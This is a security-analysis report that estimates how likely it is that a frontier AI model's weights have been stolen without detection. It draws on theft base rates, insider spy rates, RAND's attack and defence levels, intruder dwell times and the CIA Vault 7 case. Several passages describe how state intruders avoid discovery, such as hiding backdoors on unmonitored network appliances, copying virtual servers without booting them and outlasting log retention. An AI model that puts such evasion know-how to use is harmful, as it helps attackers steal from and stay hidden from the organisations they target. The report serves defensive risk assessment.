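However, we can estimate undetected theft using the theft rate instead of the success rate. We get the theft rate by dividing thefts by years of exposure, which are easier to count than attempts. An analyst would list all the organisations of a certain kind, including those with no known thefts, and add up the years for which each was a worthwhile target.

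Suppose that 20 such companies suffered six known thefts over 15 years. That is six thefts in 300 company-years, or 0.02 a year for each company. If only a quarter of thefts become known, the true rate is 0.08. An analyst with a broader list of 100 companies might find the same six thefts, which would make the known rate 0.004. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 1% at a rate of 0.004 and 21% at a rate of 0.08. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which companies the analyst lists and how many thefts they assume stay hidden.

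Intrusions can be counted for a single victim, but the count is easy to misread. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions three state intrusions at Microsoft that came to light between 2021 and January 2024: the one through the engineer's computer, the one with the signing key, and another in which a different state reached senior email accounts and source code. That looks like roughly one a year. However, the first two, both by Storm-0558, may belong to the same operation, and the board was examining Microsoft because an intruder had succeeded there. Microsoft is also a much larger target than an AI start-up, and an intruder can get in without taking a company's most closely guarded secret. One a year is therefore far too high an estimate for the theft of weights, though the repeated intrusions suggest that states keep coming back to a target they value.

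### Which organisations are comparable

Choosing a comparison class, the group of organisations whose history should apply to AI developers, affects the result more than any arithmetic that follows.

Like AI developers, software suppliers such as Microsoft, RSA and F5 are private companies that rely on hundreds of outside products and contractors, and their staff need fast access to valuable files. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft through a company Microsoft had bought, and the people who used Anthropic's Mythos without permission in April 2026 benefited from an earlier break-in at a data supplier. But a state would steal model weights for their own value, whereas states break into software suppliers largely to get at the suppliers' customers, as they did with the signing key and could do with F5's list of flaws.

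A weapons programme is a better comparison for the motive to steal a frontier model. Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union years of work, and a stolen model could do the same for a rival in AI, which makes a long and expensive operation worthwhile. The Manhattan Project kept its scientists at guarded sites and read their outgoing mail. AI developers let their staff take laptops home, and they have to keep copies of the weights on machines that serve millions of customers. In these respects, weights look easier to steal than bomb secrets were. Their size makes them harder to steal, because no one can memorise a trillion numbers, while the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs could carry a bomb design in his head or on a few sheets of paper.

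Intelligence agencies are probably the best-defended targets, and they have lost secrets too, as the CIA did when an employee gave its hacking tools to WikiLeaks, so a company with weaker defences should not expect to stop every theft. But agencies also face more attempts than most companies, and they are protected by vetting and isolated networks that few AI developers could copy without greatly slowing their research.

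Chip designers, like AI developers, are commercial companies, and their most valuable files are large designs that outside manufacturers need to see. But someone who steals a chip design still needs one of the few factories in the world that can make it, while someone who steals model weights needs only computers, which can belong to someone else. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes suspected state hackers who installed and ran a freely available AI model on their victims' cloud machines. Hijacked machines might provide enough computing power for a small operation.

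Since no class fits well, an analyst can take a weighted average of several. Suppose someone guesses that software suppliers lose their most valuable secret 0.03 times a year, intelligence agencies 0.05 times and weapons programmes 0.3 times. Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% give a combined rate of 0.088 thefts a year, and the weapons programmes account for two thirds of it. Cutting their weight to 5% and raising the software suppliers' to 75% lowers the rate to about 0.048.

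All of these inputs are invented, but the exercise shows where two informed people would disagree. Someone who thinks states treat frontier models as a strategic prize will give weapons programmes more weight than someone who thinks states still treat the models as commercial products. The right weight has probably risen over the past few years, so a single rate for a company's whole history would be misleading. Choosing the classes and weights before looking at the famous cases would also help, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever class confirms a hunch.

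### How many insiders work for someone else

Some employees may already have permission to open a model's weights, so a state that compromises one of them may not have to hack past the developer's defences. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI could develop, Dean (2025) assumed that a rival state has compromised about 0.5% of the employees with privileged access at the leading US developer, meaning that they are actively leaking sensitive information to it as spies or under coercion. He put the number of employees at about 1,000 in 2024, which implies about five compromised people, and expected the share to peak at 1% in 2026.

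Dean justified the 0.5% in a single clause, as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. This base-rate argument can be checked. Historians have identified at least five Soviet spies with jobs in the project, and five out of 1,000 is 0.5%. The five are Fuchs, another physicist named Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the army engineers George Koval and Oscar Seborer.

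Dean's rate depends heavily on the number 1,000. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its height, and five spies out of 125,000 is 0.004%. Dean is right to leave out construction workers who knew nothing about the bomb, but then he should also leave out any spies who were not among the top 1,000 people. A machinist probably was not. If only the two physicists were, the rate is 0.2%.

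Both counts are also very small, so chance makes the underlying rate uncertain. Even if we accept all five spies and all 1,000 colleagues, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. For two spies, it runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The number of known spies may also still grow, since historians did not identify Seborer until 2019, more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos. Three or four years without finding a spy is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer has none on its staff.

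It is harder to say whether people today would spy as often, because some differences from wartime would raise the rate and others would lower it. Fuchs and Hall volunteered out of political conviction while the Soviet Union and the United States were allies. A foreign service seeking a source at an AI developer would probably rely more on money or threats to relatives, or it could send an applicant with a false identity. Wartime vetting didn't stop Fuchs, but it was stricter than vetting at most technology companies.

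Recent cases provide only a weak check on the 0.5% rate. If five developers each had 1,000 such employees, that rate would mean 25 compromised people. Two cases are public, those of the convicted former Google employee and the arrested OpenAI engineer, and it isn't clear that the engineer was working for a state. One or two known cases would fit 25 actual ones if fewer than a tenth become public, but they would also fit a rate well below 0.5%.

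The effect of the rate depends heavily on how many people have access:

| Employees with access | At least one compromised, at 0.05% | At 0.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The 2% column matches Nevo's example of a chief executive who is 98% sure of each employee. Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights in late 2024. If that number and his 0.5% are both right, each of those companies almost certainly had at least one compromised employee with access to the weights.

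An employee who leaks secrets may not be able to steal the weights. Dean's rate concerns people who leak secrets, and a useful research idea may fit into a kilobyte, whereas leaking a model would mean getting terabytes past the company's monitoring. Suppose that one compromised employee in five could do that. With 50 employees and a rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one is both compromised and able to take the weights is about 5%, compared with 22% for at least one being compromised. With 1,000 employees, the chance that at least one could take the weights is still 63%. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence about the theft of research secrets than about the theft of weights, because its spies did not have to move such a large file.

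The table also assumes that every employee is equally likely to be a spy, independently of the others, which is probably wrong. A foreign intelligence service wants a source, and it may stop looking once it has a good one. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 would then reduce the risk by less than the table suggests, because the service would concentrate on the remaining 50. In Dean's own forecast, the US company cuts privileged access to about 200 people in 2027, and China still keeps one spy among them until August.

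A rate of 0.5% is therefore a defensible guess for employees who can read a company's most valuable secrets, but anything from 0.05% to 1% is about as defensible. An estimate of weight theft that uses this rate should apply it only to people who can read the weights, and should include a separate probability that those people could get the weights out.

### How often attackers go after AI developers

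Past thefts from other organisations would matter little if states had no interest in AI developers. The best public information about attempts comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers through Google's own systems and investigations by its security firm, Mandiant. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for skilled and patient groups that usually work for states. It had, however, frequently seen private companies try to copy models through distillation.

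Google Threat Intelligence Group's message had changed seven months later, when it published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 8 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google found that state-backed spies and criminal extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. The targets included AI companies and organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare.

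The clearest state example is a Chinese group that Google calls UNC6508, which targets AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Google had traced its attacks on research organisations there back to 2023, according to eSecurity Planet. Extortion gangs have also stolen models, prompts and source code, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. One victim was a company that makes AI tools for generating media, according to SecurityBrief. Extortion cases will be over-represented among known thefts, because a gang has to tell its victim about the theft to demand a ransom, while a spy has every reason to keep it secret.

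These findings show that some states want AI secrets and that criminals have already taken models from some companies, but they don't include a known theft of a frontier model's weights. The word "increasingly" doesn't give a number, and Google's statements in February and September covered different things, so they don't show that state attacks on frontier developers went from zero to common in seven months. Google can count only the attacks that it or its customers notice, which leaves out the most careful ones. It also sells security services and develops frontier models, which gives it an unusually good view of the attacks but a commercial interest in people taking them seriously.

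AI also lets a group attempt more attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) covers a further Google report from November. Google found a server on which AI programs compared software before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on machines that had not yet installed the update, without human involvement. Google also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 that used flaws that had no fix, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Suspected Chinese spies are among those experimenting with automated attack tools, and Google found that one Chinese group was building its own.

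Google says these tools currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. More automated attacks may therefore add many failed or detected attempts and few hidden thefts. But Google expects the tools to become stealthier. If they do, break-in rates from the years of OPM and Aurora, when every intrusion took skilled people's time, will be too low for the coming years.

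The theft rate is the number of serious attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If a developer faces five serious attempts a year and each has a 4% chance of success, the rate is 0.2 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18%. If the number of attempts doubles and the chance of success stays the same, that figure rises to 33%. Nobody outside the developers and the intelligence services knows how many attempts there are, and the developers see only some of them. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the developer's defences, both of which security researchers have tried to grade.

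## What RAND's security levels say about a theft attempt

Google DeepMind, the AI 2027 forecasters and an industry task force all use the scales in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* to describe security. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, should be able to stop an OC3 attack. The scales help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how many attempts there are.

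### Five classes of attack

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
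| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

RAND classifies individual operations rather than the organisations that run them, so the same intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another that matters more to it. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The class of operation a developer faces therefore depends on both how skilled a state is and how much it wants the developer's model.

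The budgets understate what states can do. Finding a usable flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already knows of one can reuse it at little extra cost.

RAND put rogue employees in OC3 with criminal gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, so an OC4 or OC5 operation can have an insider as well as a state's money and tools. A developer that can stop a disgruntled employee may still fail to stop one whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited and equipped.

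### How experts scored 38 attack methods

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed then judged how feasible each method was for each class of attack. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies and four more had previously. The rest included six government security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND collected first estimates, showed the experts the tentative results, asked for corrections, and then brought experts together in workshops. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The published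 scores are rough, rounded averages, and RAND ignored any opinion that known cases contradicted.

A score of 1 means that the method has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The scores for the two state-level classes were:

| Group of methods | Number of methods | Scores for OC4 | Scores for OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
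| Using stolen or guessed logins | 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping | 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 3 to 4 | 5 |

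An OC3 operation scores 5 on two of the 38 methods, an OC4 operation on nine and an OC5 operation on 20. Those 20 include all five kinds of human intelligence, such as bribing employees or getting a spy hired. The AI-specific group of methods includes distillation, which doesn't count as theft of weights in this report.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if many steps remained, so these scores don't show that a state would nearly always get the weights. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, except that an attack on a particular defence had to overcome that defence. A frontier developer should be harder to attack than such a company.

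Multiplying the scores doesn't give the chance of a complete theft. RAND's experts were already supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that a method depends on, so multiplying would count some of the difficulty twice. For a theft with five steps that each had an 80% chance, it would give 0.8⁵, or 33%. An attacker can also choose among several routes. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one works is 55%.

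RAND is also inconsistent about which attacker the scores describe. A note to the scores refers to an arbitrary member of the class, but the fuller explanation refers to the member best able to carry out that attack. Under the second reading, the OC4 scores would overstate how well a typical intelligence agency would do.

The experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, than about weaker ones, and more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers and some of the methods that matter most when estimating the probability of state theft. RAND thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

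### Five levels of defence

RAND then worked out which defences would stop each class of attack. It first placed each security measure in the lowest level at which the matching attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method the measure is meant to stop. It then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should achieve | Examples of measures |
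|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stops criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
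| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

RAND gave no percentages for "likely", and its wording for SL5 is even weaker. It also distinguished a level's goal from the list of measures for reaching it, which it called a benchmark. A developer could implement every measure in the SL4 benchmark and still lose its weights to an OC4 operation. For example, strong protection around the main copy of the weights is little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

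Experts disagreed about how much protection the upper benchmarks would provide. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

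A security level describes how well a developer prevents theft, not how well it notices a theft it failed to prevent. Moving to a higher level lowers the prior probability of a theft, but it raises the detection probability only if the new measures include better monitoring. RAND's SL3 benchmarks add automatic searches for unusual activity and frequent checks for signs of a break-in. At SL4, developers also test whether they can steal their own weights, which would provide some of the missing data on how often they notice a theft.

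### Where the developers stand

No independent audit that places a frontier developer on RAND's scale appears to be public. Only outsiders' guesses and the developers' own statements are available.

Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given in May of that year, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some developers were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works with the developers, so she is better informed than most outsiders. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that nobody had stated these levels publicly. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark rules this out, so a developer that allowed it had not finished SL2.

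In April 2025, Dean gave a slightly lower estimate, placing OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 as of December 2024, mainly because he assumed that many employees could work with the weights. He thought that more established companies such as Google might be at SL3, and he expected the leading US developers to reach SL3 in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, which fits his forecast. This is weak confirmation, because both are guesses that may rest on the same public information.

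The developers' own statements are mostly about their plans. According to AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, Google DeepMind's policy recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, with SL4 only for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, with no details that would make them credible and no way to hold the company to them.

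In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also criticizes DeepMind for planning only SL2 for a model that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He says OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But a company's actual security can be better than its commitments, so neither policy shows how well the company protects its weights today.

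Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard. AI Lab Watch quotes the company as saying this should make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is the company's own assessment, and "most attackers" could exclude the few states best able to steal the weights.

Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI's code repository provides a rough check on all of these claims. Its time and budget, under three days and $3,000, were closer to OC2 than to OC3. RAND's SL2 benchmark covers a company's other sensitive systems as well as its weights, so the intrusion suggests that at least part of OpenAI's network fell short of SL2. The intrusion is a reason to doubt the more generous guesses, although OpenAI may protect its weights much better than its code, and most professionals who try to get in may fail.

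Auditors may soon have firmer standards to work with. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, scheduled a workshop on AI data centre security for July, at which one speaker was to present a RAND standard for SL3 and another a set of requirements for SL5. NIST also published draft guidance on the same subject and took comments until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's briefing.

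For now, SL2 to SL3 is a reasonable assumption for the leading US developers from late 2024 to 2026, with some above and some below. An OC4 operation against them would be stronger than anything their defences were designed to stop, but it could still fail. RAND describes what an SL3 defence should do against an OC3 attack, but gives no figure for the same defence against OC4 or OC5. The experts disagreed so widely that an estimated chance of success anywhere from a few per cent to well over half would be defensible.

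### SL5 does not exist yet

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could then achieve SL5. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. It starts with buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, which doesn't imply that either endorses the draft.

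Under the draft, the weights would stay in enclaves, small parts of an isolated network that run only approved software. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure failed. Dean associates stealing weights with a rate of two terabytes a month, which is less than one megabyte a second, or about as much as streaming a film in high definition. That traffic could easily go unnoticed in a busy data centre. If the hardware allowed only a hundredth of that rate, a theft that would have taken two months would take almost 17 years.

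The limit would also obstruct legitimate work. Developers would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train a single model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips also fall short of the draft's requirements. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attack.

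No frontier model released so far has had SL5 protection, and probably none will before 2028. If one of the most capable states has already made stealing such a model a top priority, the developer has little reason to assume that its defences stopped the theft. The probability of an OC5 theft therefore depends mainly on whether any state has attempted such an operation, which RAND's scales don't measure.

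### From one attempt to twelve

The probability that someone has stolen a model depends on how many attackers have tried as well as on the developer's security level, so even a perfectly accurate level would not give that probability. An SL1 developer that nobody attacks keeps its weights, and enough attackers may succeed even against a developer at SL4.

Dean replaced RAND's "likely" with a number, defining a developer as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. If one attempt follows another for two years, making twelve in all, and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all twelve fail is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%.

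| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 2 attempts | In 6 | In 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 20% | 36% | 74% | 93% |

Twelve attempts in two years may be too many for OC4, since RAND describes such an operation as taking about a year. A single team running one operation at a time would make only two attempts, which lowers the probability of theft from 46% to 10%. Twelve attempts would require about six teams working in parallel. On the other hand, Dean's 95% covers only thefts that take less than two months, so it excludes a thief who successfully copies the weights over six months.

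The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because they all meet the same defences. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has a serious weakness that lets each attempt succeed 41% of the time, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is about 20%, down from 46% if the attempts were independent. The expected number of successes is 0.6 in both cases. In the second case, though, most of the expected successes come from the scenario where the developer has the weakness and several attempts succeed, and successes after the first don't affect whether a theft has happened.

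Attackers and developers can both learn from failed attempts, which can raise or lower the chance that a later attempt succeeds. An attacker that fails may keep a stolen password or a map of the network for next time. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each attempt, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 74%. A developer that notices a failed attempt can fix the weakness that the attacker used. If the chance of success instead falls by a tenth of its current value after each attempt, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 31%. But a developer learns only from the attempts it notices, so it will learn least from the most careful attackers.

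For a developer that stops 95% of attempts on average, 46% is probably too high. Outsiders know very little about how well any developer's defences work, and because that uncertainty applies to every attempt, it alone could halve the figure. But a 5% chance of success per attempt is too low for a developer at SL2 or SL3 that faces an OC4 operation. If each such attempt had a 20% chance of success, two independent attempts would give a 36% chance of theft.

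The number of attempts remains the weakest input. RAND cites leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which suggests how many a leading state can run in a year. But nobody has published the share of any state's operations that target AI developers. If a state ran 200 operations a year, a developer targeted by 1% of them would face two a year, while one targeted by 0.1% would face one every five years.

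### Are the 2024 scores out of date?

RAND released its study in mid-2024, so the experts gave their scores before AI was much help to hackers. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. By late 2026, Google had found AI programs writing and launching attacks without human involvement.

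RAND marked seven of the 38 methods because it expected their scores to change quickly. These were the five AI-specific methods, password cracking, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It did not mark the search for unknown software flaws, where AI has since made an obvious difference.

However, this affects the scores of states less than those of weaker attackers. For finding and exploiting an individual unknown flaw, OC4 and OC5 operations already had the top score of 5 in 2024, while OC1 scored 1 and OC2 scored 2. AI may let a small group do what used to take a large one, as Hacktron's cheap intrusion suggests. It probably helps states mainly by letting them make more attempts with the same staff. AI seems to help less with bribing an employee or breaking into a building, so the scores for those methods are probably less outdated.

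*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, offers some further support. It examined the theft of research secrets and drew on 20 experts, consulted mainly around a workshop in May 2025. The experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly get in through third-party software. The 2024 study had given OC1 the lowest possible score for every kind of supply-chain attack. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because research secrets are easier to steal than weights and the later experts gave yes-or-no answers that RAND converted to a five-point scale.

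Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the 2024 budgets for each class. If $10,000 buys a much more capable attack than it did in 2024, a developer that uses the budget to prepare for OC2 will underestimate the attacks it faces. RAND also defines each class by the number and skill of the people whose work the attack is comparable to, and that is a safer guide.

AI helps defenders too, so it could also make the old scores too pessimistic. Nevo doubts that defenders will keep up, because they usually have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate its use across critical systems, while an attacker can start using it at once. This argument is weaker for frontier developers than for most organisations, because they can use their most capable models to search their own code for flaws before an attacker has anything comparable.

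But that head start only helps with what a developer can inspect and repair. Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic through flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic couldn't fix by itself. It therefore seems reasonable to leave RAND's success scores for state attackers roughly unchanged and to assume that these attackers make more attempts per year than in 2024.

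## How long intrusions go unnoticed

A successful attack counts as an undetected theft only until the developer discovers it. If developers found every theft within a week, a theft would rarely stay secret long enough to spoil a plan. Security firms publish figures on how long victims take to find intruders. For spies, the typical delay is several months, but the figures cover only intruders that someone eventually found.

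### Two weeks for most intruders, four months for spies

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that the Google-owned firm spent investigating break-ins in 2025. The median dwell time (the time from an intruder's first access to discovery) was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage intrusions, the median was 122 days.

The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long a theft of model weights would go unnoticed, because it includes ransomware attacks, in which intruders lock up a victim's files and demand payment. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Across all cases, victims found the first sign of an intruder themselves 52% of the time, outsiders alerted them 34% of the time, and attackers announced themselves the other 14%.

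Mandiant attributes most of the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs. Groups engaged in espionage made up 16% of those it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. The higher median therefore doesn't mean victims got worse at noticing intruders, and the share who found the intruder themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

The North Korean IT workers also had a median dwell time of 122 days. They are a useful comparison for AI developers because Anthropic lists applicants with false identities among the threats to its weights. Someone hired under a false name has a real login and a reason to be on the network, so alarms designed to detect hackers may never go off.

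### More than a year inside

Some spies go unnoticed for much longer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a network at will. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how suspected Chinese spies used it against US law firms, software providers and other technology companies. They went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage cases. If an intruder faces the same chance of discovery every day, the median is about 0.69 times the mean, or 272 days. On that assumption, BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted a little over twice as long as the typical espionage case.

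The spies installed BRICKSTORM on firewalls, remote-access servers and similar equipment that can't run ordinary detection software. Security teams often don't monitor these machines, or don't know they have them. From there the spies used genuine passwords to reach other machines. In at least two cases they copied entire virtual servers that held passwords and other secrets, then read the files without switching the copies on, so the security software inside never ran. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder deleted such a copy within half an hour. The spies also logged in to several victims' internal code stores and downloaded whole repositories, which can look like an engineer's normal work to a monitoring system.

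Intruders like these are also hard to expel. After one victim began investigating, the spies installed a new BRICKSTORM program with a timer that kept it from contacting them until a date months away. Anyone watching for suspicious traffic before then would have seen none from that program.

### When the logs run out

Companies delete logs of logins, connections and file transfers after a while to save storage, and Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period. With 90 days of logs, an investigator who finds an intruder on day 393 of an intrusion can see what happened since day 303, but not how the intruder got in or what left the network during the first ten months. Yoder and colleagues ran into this problem in many of the BRICKSTORM cases.

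If the daily chance of discovery is constant, a median of 122 days before discovery implies a mean of about 176 days. Roughly 60% of intrusions, or e^(−90/176), would then go unnoticed for more than 90 days.

| Intrusions | Older than 90 days when found | Older than a year when found |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage (median 122 days) | 60% | 13% |
| BRICKSTORM (mean 393 days) | 80% | 40% |

Losing the logs matters most when the thief doesn't stay in the network. Suppose a spy copies a model's weights in January, removes the malware and leaves. In June the developer gets a tip, or buys a better tool for detecting such thefts. If its logs only go back to March, it has no records from January to search. It can't confirm or rule out the theft, and later improvements to its security won't change that.

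Other evidence may survive. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the spies had removed their program, and investigators found it only in old backups. A foreign official might also defect and reveal the theft, or the stolen model might turn up, but a developer can't count on either.

Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network equipment for at least a year and sending logs straight to central storage, because intruders erase the ones they can reach. A developer that wants to find old thefts has good reason to keep its records of outgoing data for as long as the weights remain valuable.

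### Intrusions that nobody found

Mandiant can't measure the dwell time of an intruder whom nobody found. If spies carried out 100 thefts and the victims discovered all of them, half within 122 days, investigators would publish a median dwell time of 122 days. They would publish the same median if spies carried out 1,000 thefts and the victims discovered only 100, half of those within 122 days. The never-noticed fraction, q, is the share of thefts that the victim would never discover. It is zero in the first case and 90% in the second, so investigators can't estimate q from dwell times alone.

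Published figures probably understate how long intrusions go unnoticed, even for thefts that victims eventually discover. When attacks are becoming more common, most of them are recent, and a recent attack is known only if someone found it quickly. If the true mean delay were one year and the number of attacks doubled every year, the mean delay among the cases investigators saw would be about seven months. The bias may be severe for AI developers, because states have only recently shown much interest in them. If a state first stole a model two years ago, no state theft on record can have gone unnoticed for more than two years.

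Mandiant's figures on who finds intruders suggest that q is well above zero. Excluding cases where the attackers announced themselves, outsiders alerted the victim in 34 of the remaining 86 cases, or 40%. Without those alerts, some of these victims would have found the intruder later and some never would have. Outsiders often spot an intrusion because the thieves reuse a server that outsiders are watching or use what they stole against somebody else, as with Microsoft's signing key, but a stolen model gives outsiders much less to notice.

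### The CIA's year without knowing

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016. The agency did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks made its announcement about a year later.

The CIA's own task force wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a hostile state and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that this would be true for the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that individual units ran for their own work. The assessment is public because the report later served as evidence in a court case. Senator Wyden obtained the redacted text from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following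 Damning CIA Report*.

The task force wrote "might", which is more cautious than some summaries suggest, and it wrote this about a year and a half after the theft, so "still unaware" doesn't mean that the CIA would never have found out. The network was also very poorly monitored. Nobody recorded what users did on it, staff shared administrator passwords, and no effective controls stopped people from copying data to portable drives. An AI developer that watches its weights closely should notice a theft sooner. But the CIA's hacking unit put off security measures to build tools faster, even though the CIA already knew how damaging such leaks were, and a developer rushing to release a model faces the same temptation.

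Although some of the stolen data had been published online, the task force could say only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower, and the weights of a frontier model would fit within the difference.

The CIA task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have one of the archives, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when the archive held newer ones. The archive was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. This gives some support to RAND's view that the size of model weights helps the defender.

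### An intruder found, a theft missed

Discovering an intruder doesn't necessarily reveal what they copied. Mandiant has seen spies clear logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to work out what data they took or when. Some victims have to assume the worst because they can't rule it out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that the kind of network equipment BRICKSTORM targets stores so little data that investigators may struggle even to confirm that an attacker was there.

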